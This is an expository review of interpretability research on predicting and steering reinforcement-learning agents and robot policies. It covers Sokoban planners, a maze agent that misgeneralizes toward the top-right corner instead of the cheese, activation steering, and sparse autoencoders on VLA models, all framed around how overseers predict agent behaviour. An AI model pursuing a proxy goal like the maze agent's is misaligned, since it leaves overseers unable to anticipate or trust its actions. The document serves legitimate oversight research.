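Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained four kinds of agent to play Sokoban, then trained separate networks to predict what each agent would do. The agents differ mainly in how they plan:

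- MuZero has a world model, a network that learns to predict what each action will lead to. Before every move, it tries out sequences of actions in this model, using a search procedure that its designers wrote, and takes the action it explored most often.
- Thinker also has a world model but learns for itself how to use it.
- DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, has no world model. It carries activations over from one step to the next and updates them several times before each move. It behaves as though it plans, and solves more levels when it gets extra time before acting.
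- IMPALA, named after its training algorithm, has no world model and shows no signs of planning.

In the first task, the predictor had to get all of the agent's next five actions right for a prediction to count as correct. With four directions to move in, there are 1,024 possible sequences of five moves. The predictors learned from up to 50,000 recorded steps of the trained agent, so the task tested predictions in new situations similar to the recorded ones.

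The second task was to predict whether the agent would, within five steps, stand on a randomly chosen empty square that Chung and colleagues had painted blue. The colour had no effect on the rules or the reward. Standing on the square can therefore represent any event an overseer cares about that did not affect the reward in training, such as a robot arm passing over an open laptop.

### What the agents' internal states added

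When the predictor received only the current board and action, it correctly predicted all five of MuZero's next actions 40% of the time. This rose to 87% when it also received MuZero's plan, the sequence that MuZero's search had explored most often. If mistakes at each step were independent, these figures would correspond to about 83% and 97% accuracy per action. MuZero can still depart from the plan because it searches again before every move. Thinker's plans improved the predictions by a similar amount.

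For DRC and IMPALA, the predictor received activations instead of a plan, and its action predictions improved only moderately. Chung and colleagues suggest the activations may have helped because they contain a plan, or just because they describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. Their experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

The activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't improve the event predictions. Chung and colleagues think the networks probably ignore the blue square because it has no effect on reward. Adding activations from earlier layers of IMPALA improved the event predictions slightly, perhaps because those layers still encode the colour.

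Plans helped to predict the event for MuZero and Thinker, partly because the researchers added a term to the world models' loss that penalised errors anywhere in the predicted image, including the blue square. Training only to predict rewards would have done little to make a model represent the square. Similarly, an overseer who wants to know whether an arm will come near a child can't assume that a planning robot's world model includes the child.

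### Simulating the agent in a world model

Chung and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require reading the agent's internal state. They trained a world model alongside each DRC and IMPALA agent, let the trained agent act in it for five steps, and gave the resulting sequence to the predictor. With an accurate world model, the predictor forecast both actions and events even better than it did from the plans of MuZero and Thinker. The agents always took their most probable action and the model closely reproduced the game, so the simulated steps were nearly the same as the real ones.

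They didn't simulate MuZero and Thinker in this way, because those agents look ahead at every step. Simulating five steps of either agent would have required a world model that stayed accurate for about ten steps.

World models of real environments are rarely this accurate, so Chung and colleagues repeated the tests with three kinds of deliberate difficulty:

| Change | What went wrong in the world model's predictions |
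|---|---|
| A much smaller world model | A box passed through a wall, and the blue square disappeared |
| The game ignored 25% of the agent's actions at random | The agent gradually faded from the image |
| The display showed the agent up to one square from its true position | The agent disappeared completely |

Action predictions generally lost less accuracy for the agents with plans than for the simulated agents. A plan can still be informative when the predicted images are poor, because MuZero's search mainly needs good estimates of reward. A simulated agent has to respond to the faulty images, which may be unlike its training data, so it may act differently than it would in the real game. Neither method was consistently more robust for predicting events.

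This comparison has some weaknesses. It measures how far accuracy fell, and simulation started higher, so a larger fall doesn't necessarily mean lower final accuracy. Chung and colleagues also trained only one agent of each kind for each difficulty.

Both methods are harder to apply to robots. Simulating a policy that uses cameras requires a model that generates realistic video, which Chung and colleagues say may be too difficult for tasks like driving. Reading a plan requires a policy that makes one explicitly, and a VLA's action chunk contains only commands. Many robot policies are therefore most like DRC, in that any plan would be somewhere in the activations.

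### Plans inside DRC

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such a plan. They labelled every square of the board with the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after recording whole games.

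They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from DRC's activations. DRC's layers keep the shape of the board, with 32 activations for each square. For one square, a probe uses these 32 activations, $g$, to compute a score $w_k^\top g$ for each of the five possible labels, where $w_k$ is the list of weights for label $k$. It predicts the label with the highest score. The probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out a plan itself. The probes predicted the labels far better than similar probes that received the board instead of the activations.

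When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted labels as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes changed before the agent moved. In one example, the agent first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate during the wait.

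To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues edited the activations in levels with a short and a long way to reach the same result. They added the weights for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the weights for a direction at the start of the long one:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

An edit counted as successful if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. The table gives the success rates for edits to each of DRC's three layers and for random vectors of similar size.

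| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe weights | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The probes therefore detected something that affects the agent's choices. Random vectors also worked about 30% of the time in most cases, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the network at those squares. But disturbance alone can't explain rates of 90% or more.

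These results favour the first of Chung and colleagues' explanations, that DRC's activations contain a plan. It is less clear why the activations helped Chung and colleagues' predictor only moderately. Bush and colleagues trained their agent for ten times as many steps, so its plans may have been better developed. Bush and colleagues' labels also show where each box will go but not which box the agent will push first, which is necessary for predicting the next five actions.

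### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that much of another DRC agent's plan is visible without a probe. The agent's three layers have 96 channels in total, and each channel is a grid with one activation per square. They inspected the channels one at a time and found 59 that encode future movement. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. Some channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, while others predict moves later in the game.

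The researchers tested how much these channels mattered by erasing the information each one carried over from the previous step. Erasing it from all 59 movement channels cut the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it from a random 37 of the 59 still cut the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of movement channels explains only part of the difference.

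Taufeeque and colleagues also compared editing these channels with editing along the directions found by earlier probes. They measured how often each kind of edit made the agent switch to an action the researchers had chosen. For the agent's own movement, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time and editing with the probe 20.7%. For the movement of boxes, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%. They conclude that the probes had found a predictive representation, not a causal one, because the probes gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan. That seems right for the agent's movement but too strong for the boxes, where the two rates are close.

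An overseer who only wants a prediction may accept a probe that uses correlated channels, as long as the correlation holds. But the correlation may fail in a new kind of level, and the probe could then indicate a plan that the agent isn't following.

Knowing how the network builds its plan also let Taufeeque and colleagues predict behaviour that the reward wouldn't suggest. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step, which favours the shorter of two routes, and it generally takes that one. However, its movement channels don't encode a route's length. The network extends partial routes a few squares at a time, and the shorter one usually connects a box to its target first. The researchers used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer route. They also made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, after which an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

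The main analysis covers one trained network, but the same kinds of channels and weights appeared in four others trained with different random seeds. DRC is unusually well suited to this analysis because each activation corresponds to a place on the board. The activations of a robot policy that receives camera images may not be laid out this way.

### A maze agent and its forecasters

The work on Sokoban concerns how an agent will reach a known goal, but sometimes the goal itself is uncertain. In one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese mazes, the agent guides a mouse, and during training the cheese was always within the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top-right corner. Like the CoinRun agents, this agent could therefore learn to head for that corner instead of the cheese.

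In early 2023, TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, asked readers to predict what this agent would do when the cheese was elsewhere. TurnTrout is the pen name of Alex Turner, whose team had finished the first phase of its experiments but had not published them. He gave readers these facts:

- The network has 15 convolutional layers and receives an image of the whole maze.
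- It learned by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and received a reward of 10 only when it reached the cheese.
- The mouse always starts in the bottom-left corner.
- Mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and the agent can always reach the cheese.
- Training continued until the agent reliably found the cheese in the training mazes.

The range of maze sizes matters because the top-right region covers the whole of any maze of 5 by 5 squares or smaller, so the agent had practised finding cheese anywhere in a small maze. Going to the cheese and going to the top right were nearly equivalent only in larger mazes.

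TurnTrout asked for a description of how the agent would behave and which features of a maze would affect it. TurnTrout also asked for probabilities, such as how likely it was that a linear probe could locate the cheese from activations halfway through the network, that the team could greatly reduce the agent's pursuit of cheese without spoiling its ability to reach the corner, and that they could send it to a range of other places by editing at most 0.01% of its activations. Another question was whether the agent would turn out to have one goal, several goals that depend on the situation, or something stranger.

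Many of the questions concern a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner separate. A maze without one can't show which goal the agent prefers, because the cheese lies on the way to the corner.

Several readers posted forecasts. One, who had already discussed the results a little with the team, expected the agent to go to the top right unless the cheese was close, with a sharp cutoff at perhaps five squares. This reader thought straight-line distance would matter but route length would not.

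Another reader predicted that the agent would take the shortest path to the cheese in very small mazes, but in very large ones would go to the top-right region first and then look for the cheese. They were 75% confident that in very large mazes the agent would reach cheese in the top-left or bottom-right within a set number of steps less than a third of the time. They were also 75% confident that the team couldn't easily edit the activations to send it there.

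A third reader gave a probability for each distance that might affect the agent's choice. These forecasts are the easiest to compare with the results.

### What the agent did

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reported the first results. In mazes with a decision square, the agent reached the cheese 69.1% of the time. When it didn't, it often went towards the top-right corner, sometimes stopping short of it.

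The team then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns several measurements into a probability, to the outcomes of runs in 8,000 mazes. For 83.3% of 2,000 further mazes, it correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right for 69.1% of them, so the regression made just over half as many errors. Some of its errors may have been unavoidable, because the agent chooses its actions partly at random.

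The regression used four distances. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when:

- the cheese was close to the top-right corner in a straight line,
- the route from the decision square to the cheese was short,
- the decision square was close to the cheese in a straight line,
- the decision square was far from the top-right corner.

Turner and colleagues gave particular attention to the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese. If an agent's only goal were to collect its reward quickly, its decisions would depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not on this distance. Before the project began, Turner had proposed testing whether straight-line distance affected the agent's decisions. He expected that it would, based on shard theory, which describes a trained agent as a collection of influences on its decisions that each become stronger in certain situations.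 The fourth factor surprised the team, who suspected it was a statistical artefact.

### The re-analysis

The four distances are correlated, which makes it hard to separate their effects. For example, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese had a correlation of 0.886 with the number of steps between them. Peli Grietzer (2023) examined this problem in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* using 5,239 mazes with a decision square. Always predicting "cheese" was right in 71.4% of these mazes.

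Grietzer first tested each distance separately, then checked whether its effect kept the same direction when the regression also included other distances. Three distances passed this test and together gave an accuracy of 82.4%. The fourth factor turned out to be an artefact, as the team had suspected. The fitted formula is

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.355 \,-\, 1.405\,d_1 \,-\, 0.577\,d_2 \,-\, 0.516\,d_3)}}$$

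Here $d_1$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, $d_2$ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and $d_3$ is the straight-line distance between them. The size of the coefficients suggests each distance is measured in standard deviations from its average. If so, the agent reaches the cheese 79% of the time when all three distances are average. Moving the cheese one standard deviation further from the corner lowers this to 49%. Increasing $d_2$ alone lowers it to 69%, and increasing $d_2$ and $d_3$ together, as usually happens, lowers it to 57%.

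The evidence for $d_3$ was weak. Removing it from the formula lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs it did not lower accuracy at all. For the other two distances, the team could also edit mazes by hand and change the agent's choice as expected. Similar edits for $d_3$ were harder to make and gave mixed results. Grietzer therefore had low confidence in the effect, and Turner said that in hindsight he would not have made it a headline result.

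*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same team, again presents straight-line distance as a separate influence. It also reports that the findings were mostly consistent across more than a dozen networks trained with different cheese regions. The findings are therefore less likely to be an accident of one network, but the two distances are strongly correlated in all such mazes, so the second batch of runs is still a reason to doubt that the influence is separate.

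### How the forecasts compare

The table compares the third reader's forecasts with the results of the re-analysis. Each forecast is the probability that the agent is more likely to take the cheese when the distance is shorter and the other distances stay the same.

| Distance | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, in steps | 92% | Helps prediction alone, but its effect reverses when other distances are included |
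| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 90% | Strong support |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 73% | Strong support |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 70% | Weak support |
| Decision square to top-right square, straight line | 35% | No reliable effect |

This reader correctly expected the distance between cheese and corner to matter most. The reversal in the first row is probably another effect of the distances being correlated, so it doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

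The first reader was right that the agent would respond to nearby cheese. However, Grietzer found that the effect of distance changed fairly smoothly, without a cutoff, and the evidence was stronger for the number of steps than for straight-line distance. An overseer could rule out detours in all mazes with distant cheese if there were a cutoff at five squares, but with a smooth effect some detours would still occur.

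The training facts therefore helped readers identify plausible influences and their direction. In large training mazes, the agent had received its reward only when the cheese was near the corner, so readers could reasonably expect it to seek cheese more in new mazes when the cheese was near the corner. But they couldn't tell from these facts how strong each influence would be. The regression could estimate this only because the team had watched the agent in thousands of mazes.

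There were also too few volunteers to show how well people in general make such forecasts. TurnTrout had told them that the agent was an example of goal misgeneralization and linked to the original paper, so they knew more than how the agent was trained. Someone without that information might have expected the agent to go to the cheese every time.

### Subtracting the cheese

Turner and colleagues' first experiment on the network's activations tried to make the agent ignore the cheese. They took one maze, put the mouse at its starting square, and recorded activations halfway through the network with and without the cheese. The difference between the two recordings is the cheese vector:

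$$v = h(\text{cheese}) - h(\text{no cheese})$$

$h$ stands for the 32,768 activations at that point in the network. The team then subtracted $v$ from the activations at every step of the run. At the starting square, this must produce the same activations as a maze without cheese, because $h(\text{cheese}) - v = h(\text{no cheese})$. Once the mouse has moved, the activations are different, so the equation no longer guarantees this result.

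The subtraction still worked at most other squares. Across 100 mazes, it greatly reduced the probability that the agent would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Random changes of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent, so the effect depended on the direction of the vector.

Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect, although one might expect it to make the agent seek cheese more often. A vector from one maze usually failed in another unless the cheese was in the same place or nearby. Both results suggest that the vector carries information about cheese at a particular location rather than a general desire for cheese. Subtracting it would then remove that information, while adding it would repeat what the network had already detected. However, subtracting the vector didn't always make the agent behave as it would in a maze without cheese, so this explanation is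 incomplete.

The team also made a vector for the top-right corner by comparing activations for mazes whose top-right square was at different heights. Adding it made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make that less likely. An overseer therefore can't assume that reversing an edit will reverse its effect.

### Channel 55

The activations halfway through the network form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid. Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected and found that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. The team found 11 such channels in total. They are easier to interpret than the whole vector because their positive values move left when the cheese is moved left.

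Mini and colleagues tested whether these channels affect behaviour by carrying the cheese's position. While the agent was in one maze, they replaced the values of the 11 channels with values from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, this should change the agent's behaviour only when the position differs between the two mazes. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The changes in the same-place cases suggest that the channels also carry other information that affects the choice.

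The difference was much smaller when averaged over all positions in a maze. In an earlier test on 30 mazes, replacing the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% on average when the cheese was in a different place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. Turner thought the effect was weaker than he would expect from their explanation. One likely reason is that the agent has only one sensible way to go from most squares, so the cheese affects its choice mainly at a few junctions.

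The team then tried to steer the agent by setting a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5. The agent often went towards the part of the maze matching the edited activation and ignored the real cheese. The edit changed about 0.003% of the activations at that layer, well below the strictest limit in TurnTrout's question. Five readers had given probabilities between 1% and 40% that such a small edit would be enough. But the question also required the edit to work for a range of destinations in at least 75% of mazes, and the team's measurements are not enough to tell whether it did.

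To measure steering, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the probability of each correct action along the direct path to it. They took the geometric mean of these probabilities to make long and short paths comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are per-step probabilities, not success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow a ten-step path without deviating about 1.3% of the time, although it might still reach the target after a detour.

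Steering worked least well for squares far from the path between the start and the top-right corner, and was harder in larger mazes. This agrees with the second reader's doubt about sending the agent to the other corners of very large mazes. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than any edit, so the network must also get information about the cheese through other channels.

### Knowing where the cheese is and knowing where the agent will go

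A reader of Turner and colleagues' post asked why they described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation, when it might only encode the agent's estimate of where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation must consist of simpler computations, and that a signal which attracts the agent to a place can be one of them.

Channel 55 adds little to an overseer's predictions because it gives the cheese's position, which the overseer can already see in the image. The overseer can't tell from it whether the agent will go to the cheese, since the agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. DRC's movement channels are more useful for prediction because they encode where the agent and the boxes will go.

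The edits provided causal evidence that the regression could not. Correlations between distance and behaviour can't show which part of the network uses the cheese's position, or what would happen if the network received a false position. The team could predict roughly where the agent would go after an edit to channel 55, at least for places near its usual path.

These edits tested whether the team could change the agent's choice, not whether the agent's unedited activations could improve predictions of it. To test that directly, researchers could follow Chung and colleagues' method by training one predictor on the maze layout and another on the layout plus the activations, then comparing them at decision squares in new mazes. The layout alone already predicts the outcome more than 80% of the time, so the activations would have to help predict some of the remaining cases.

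## What a robot policy's features encode, and which it uses

Researchers could find some of the important activations in DRC and the maze agent just by looking at them. But a VLA computes thousands of activations for every image patch, word and action it processes, and most of them are hard to interpret on their own. So researchers have to separate the activations into interpretable parts, called features, and then test which features affect the robot's actions.

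### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Single activations are hard to interpret partly because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. Suppose a network has only two activations but needs to represent cups, bowls and hands. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{cup} = (1,\ 0), \qquad \text{bowl} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \text{hand} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

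If only a cup is in view, the activations are (1, 0). Their dot product with each direction gives a score of 1 for the cup and −0.5 for the other two, so the cup is easy to identify. With a cup and a bowl in view, each scores only 0.5. With all three in view, the directions cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty counter. Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts are present at once.

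A sparse autoencoder uses this sparsity to recover the directions. Its encoder turns the activations $h$ into a longer list $z$, called the sparse code, by keeping the $k$ largest entries and setting the rest to zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $z$ gives that feature's strength. Training minimises the average squared error over a batch of $B$ examples,

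$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert h_i - \hat h_i \rVert^2$$

usually with an extra term that revives features that have stopped activating. Nobody labels the features during training. Researchers name them afterwards by looking at what the robot was seeing or doing when each one was active.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders that turn 4,096 activations of OpenVLA into 32,768 possible features, of which about 64 are active at a time. The paper tested the autoencoders by replacing the activations with their reconstructions while the policy ran in simulation. At layer 16, the reconstructions captured 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but the success rate fell from 68% to 0%. OpenVLA picks each of seven action values from 256 bins, so a small error can make it pick the wrong bin. Failed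 runs typically ended with the arm almost motionless, which left the policy with the same observation at every step. $\pi_{0.5}$, which outputs continuous actions, succeeded in more than 95% of runs at every layer tested.

But $\pi_{0.5}$ can fail in a similar way. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained autoencoders on its activations averaged over 50 positions, one for each action in a chunk. The reconstructions still captured over 95% of the variance, but when the policy ran on them, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because averaging removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. An overseer should therefore check how well a policy performs on an autoencoder's reconstructions before relying on the autoencoder's features.

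### Readable and used

A probe can read a quantity that has no effect on the policy's actions, such as a cup's colour when the arm always reaches for the nearest cup. A gradient shows how much a quantity matters to the action. Let $g$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the policy's action with respect to its activations. A small change $e$ in the activations changes that log-probability by about $e^\top g$. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) averages the square of this over $N$ recorded gradients:

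$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(e^\top g_n\right)^2 = e^\top \hat F e, \qquad \hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n g_n^\top$$

If the gradient of the log-probability is 10 in one direction and 0 in another, an error of 0.1 changes the log-probability by 1 in the first direction and by 0 in the second. The ordinary autoencoder loss counts both errors equally. Training on the gradient-weighted error gave less accurate reconstructions but preserved the policy's action probabilities better. The gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so the weighted error can miss a feature that matters only when it changes a lot.

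Grant and colleagues studied the difference between what can be read from a policy's activations and what the policy uses, with five VLAs of 450 million to 7 billion parameters and more than 420,000 rollouts, nearly all simulated. They report that a linear probe on each VLA's late layers could classify the kind of instruction the policy had received, such as a correct, blank or negated one, with over 99% accuracy. Yet $\pi_{0.5}$ didn't act on the difference between being told to do a task and being told not to. It did the task in 26 of 30 runs when told to and in 29 of 30 when told not to.

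Whether a policy uses its instruction depends on the scene. In LIBERO's object suite, the objects in the scene largely reveal the task. In its goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. The table shows success rates with the correct instruction and with a blank one.

| Model | Object suite, correct | Object suite, blank | Goal suite, correct | Goal suite, blank |
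|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs the instruction in the object suite but depends on it in the goal suite. An overseer who tested it only in the object suite would wrongly conclude that it ignores language. Testing it only in the goal suite might lead the overseer to trust it to follow a correction that it would ignore. The fifth VLA, SmolVLA, failed every run in the object suite when the instruction was blank.

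Grant and colleagues also use the 99% figure to explain why fine-tuned policies fail when someone moves an object. Other researchers had blamed changes in the part of the network that processes images. Grant and colleagues reply that information about the scene is intact, because it is over 99% decodable, so the fault must lie in the action pathway, the later part that produces movements. However, the 99% figures in their results measure how well probes identify instructions and tasks. A probe can identify the instruction "pick up the cup" even if the network no longer encodes where the cup is, so these figures cannot rule out a fault in image processing.

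### Replaying one task during another

The main evidence for a fault in the action pathway comes from replacing activations. Grant and colleagues recorded $\pi_{0.5}$'s activations while it did one task, then wrote them into the policy at every step while it ran in a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the resulting actions were closer to those of the recorded task than to those of the new one. Random vectors of the same size did not have this effect, so it depended on what the activations contained. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy has learned movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

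The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. The replaced activations were in the last two of the 18 layers that produce the actions, so the policy had almost no computation left to respond to the new scene and would be expected to repeat the old movement. The effect was also weaker in other models. When Grant and colleagues counted the steps that resembled both tasks about equally, the figure was 78% for OpenVLA-OFT, 53% for X-VLA and 7% for GR00T, although they measured X-VLA and GR00T by the gripper's velocity instead of the policy's actions.

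Grant and colleagues recorded $\pi_{0.5}$'s late activations while it controlled a real arm picking up an object, then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres and replayed the activations. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air or on whatever other block was there. The late layers therefore encode a place to move to rather than an object to find. Without the replay, the policy updated that place and went to the object's new position. The test doesn't show why policies sometimes fail to make this update.

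Grant and colleagues used a different edit to find activations that help to choose the task. They first replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, so that $\pi_{0.5}$ rarely did the right task in the goal suite's shared scene. They then calculated a single direction from the difference between runs with the real instruction and runs with the filler, and added it to the activations at the filler words' positions.

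| Condition | Runs that completed the chosen task |
|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler | 12 of 150 |
| Filler, with the task's direction added | 113 of 150 |
| Filler, with a random direction added | 6 of 150 |
| Filler, with another task's direction added | 2 of 150 |

This edit worked at layer 2 of the part of $\pi_{0.5}$ that processes images and language. An early trial at layers 9 and 13 had failed, perhaps because the later parts of the network had already received the instruction by that point. Probes for the goal were most accurate at layer 13, at 76%, so an overseer who chose a layer by probe accuracy alone would have intervened in the wrong place.

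Similar edits restored the task in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. Each edit required first recording the policy as it followed the real instruction in the same scene, and the experiments didn't test whether an edit could override a competing instruction. The results therefore show how these policies represent tasks they already perform, and don't reveal goals that nobody has thought of.

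### Steering speed, height and success

If a feature drives behaviour, changing it should alter the behaviour in a predictable way. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this with single neurons, which need no autoencoder. They used the feed-forward layers, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

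Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its fixed vector. Because a VLA starts from a language model, we can compare each $w_i$ with the words in the model's vocabulary. Häon and colleagues picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons whose closest words were about speed, such as "fast" or "slow", and held their activations at a chosen value while OpenVLA ran in simulation.

The "fast" groups moved the gripper 28% further on average than the "slow" groups, and up to 149% further in one setting. But the effect ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so at least one setting had practically no effect. For neurons associated with "up", changing only late layers produced an average movement of 0.086, compared with 0.007 for changing only early ones.

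On a real arm, Häon and colleagues edited neurons in $\pi_0$-FAST, which they had fine-tuned on demonstrations with varied heights and speeds. Editing the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and editing the "slow" neurons produced the slowest commands. Both edits had more effect than adding "low" or "slow" to the instruction. Editing the "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, and the researchers suggest that the policy may already have treated its normal movement as high and fast. As with the maze agent's cheese vector, an effect in one direction didn't guarantee the opposite effect in the other. The speed figures come from edited commands that the arm never carried out, because the unedited policy was controlling it. They therefore don't show what would happen once the edits affected what the robot saw.

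Jin and colleagues used events in the robot's movement to choose which autoencoder features to test. Software finds the moments needed to reconstruct the gripper's path from straight lines, such as a turn or a stop, and groups similar moments from different runs. They then score each feature by how closely its activation follows a spike, a step up or a step down at those moments. This method selects features without anyone naming them, but it misses events that leave the path unchanged, such as a cup slipping in the gripper.

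To test a feature, Jin and colleagues multiplied its strength by a factor $\alpha$ and added only the resulting change to the activations:

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\, z_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the feature and leaves everything the autoencoder failed to capture in place. In OpenVLA, changing single features that followed events measurably lowered the success rate. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the part that processes images and language barely responded to such edits, while the part that produces actions collapsed under nearly any choice of high-scoring features.

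Grant and colleagues found the same two extremes when they removed single features. Removal had no effect in 28% of concept and task combinations for SmolVLA, 54% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. But in most layers of $\pi_{0.5}$'s action pathway, at least 40% of removals cut the success rate by 50 percentage points or more.

If removing a feature leaves the policy's behaviour unchanged or makes it collapse, the result reveals little about what the feature means. Behaviour may stay the same because other features carry the same information, so the policy may still rely on the concept. A collapse shows that the policy is sensitive to the edit, but many unrelated edits could have the same result. If removing a supposed "cup" feature makes the arm drop everything, the feature may have more to do with gripping than with cups. A change specific to the feature's label is better evidence,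 such as the arm taking a lower path after an edit to "low" neurons. The evidence is stronger still if edits of the same size to random neurons have no such effect.

### General and memorized features

Some features may represent something that recurs across many tasks, such as the gripper closing on an object. Others may be memorized from a particular demonstration and active only in its scene, for example one with a striped cloth and a cup in the corner. The difference matters to an overseer because a policy that depends on memorized features has less it can use in a new kitchen.

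Swann and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to sort features into these two groups using statistics about when each feature is active. One simple statistic would be the share of demonstrations in which a feature appears. If one feature appears during the grasp in 190 of 200 demonstrations and another appears throughout 2, we would expect the first to be general and the second to be memorized. According to Jin and colleagues, the team then labelled candidate features by comparing their activations with videos of the robot, which takes effort for each feature and doesn't establish that the feature causes the robot's behaviour. The team did test some features directly, and changing them affected which object $\pi_{0.5}$ chose on a real arm with a blank instruction.

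Whether a feature is classed as general or memorized may depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Swann and colleagues' main experiments averaged all the activations from an observation, including those for images, words and the robot's joints. Such an average could identify the particular scene, so an autoencoder trained on it might find more memorized features than one trained on separate activations. A general feature also isn't necessarily safe for a policy to rely on. A feature encoding the dashboard light that misled de Haan and colleagues' driving policy would be general by this definition, because the light came on in every recording where the driver braked.

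Testing a policy's behaviour is a separate way to check for memorization. In one long LIBERO task, Grant and colleagues found that $\pi_{0.5}$ failed all 25 runs in one range of starting layouts, but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 runs in the neighbouring ranges. X-VLA and SmolVLA also failed every run in that range, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 23 of 25 there. The failures could mean that the policies depend on remembered layouts, but because three policies share them, they could also mean that those layouts are physically harder. An overseer could check whether memorized features are active in the neighbouring layouts and absent in the failing ones.

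### Tracing a feature back to training data

An ordinary autoencoder gives each feature one direction and one strength, which suits "a cup is present" better than "the gripper is here". A position has three coordinates, so an autoencoder may divide it among many features that each cover a small region. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* uses blocks instead. Each block has several numbers, usually three, and its own small set of directions:

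$$\hat h = \sum_{j} D_j^\top z_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the list of numbers for block $j$, and the rows of $D_j$ are its directions. The encoder keeps the blocks with the longest $z_j$ and sets the others to zero. The length measures how strongly the feature is present, and the position within the block identifies which version. With one number per block, this is an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

The paper compares 21 active blocks of three numbers with 63 active ordinary features, both trained on the same roughly 50 million activations. In a test on a real robot, the instruction named one object, and the researchers edited the activations for that word to redirect the policy to another. The arm placed the other object in the basket in 56 of 60 trials with block edits and in 45 of 60 with ordinary features. Ordinary features did better when the researchers edited the image activations in new conditions.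 They reproduced 97% of the effect of replacing the activations altogether, compared with 85% for blocks, though they needed 36 features instead of 20 blocks.

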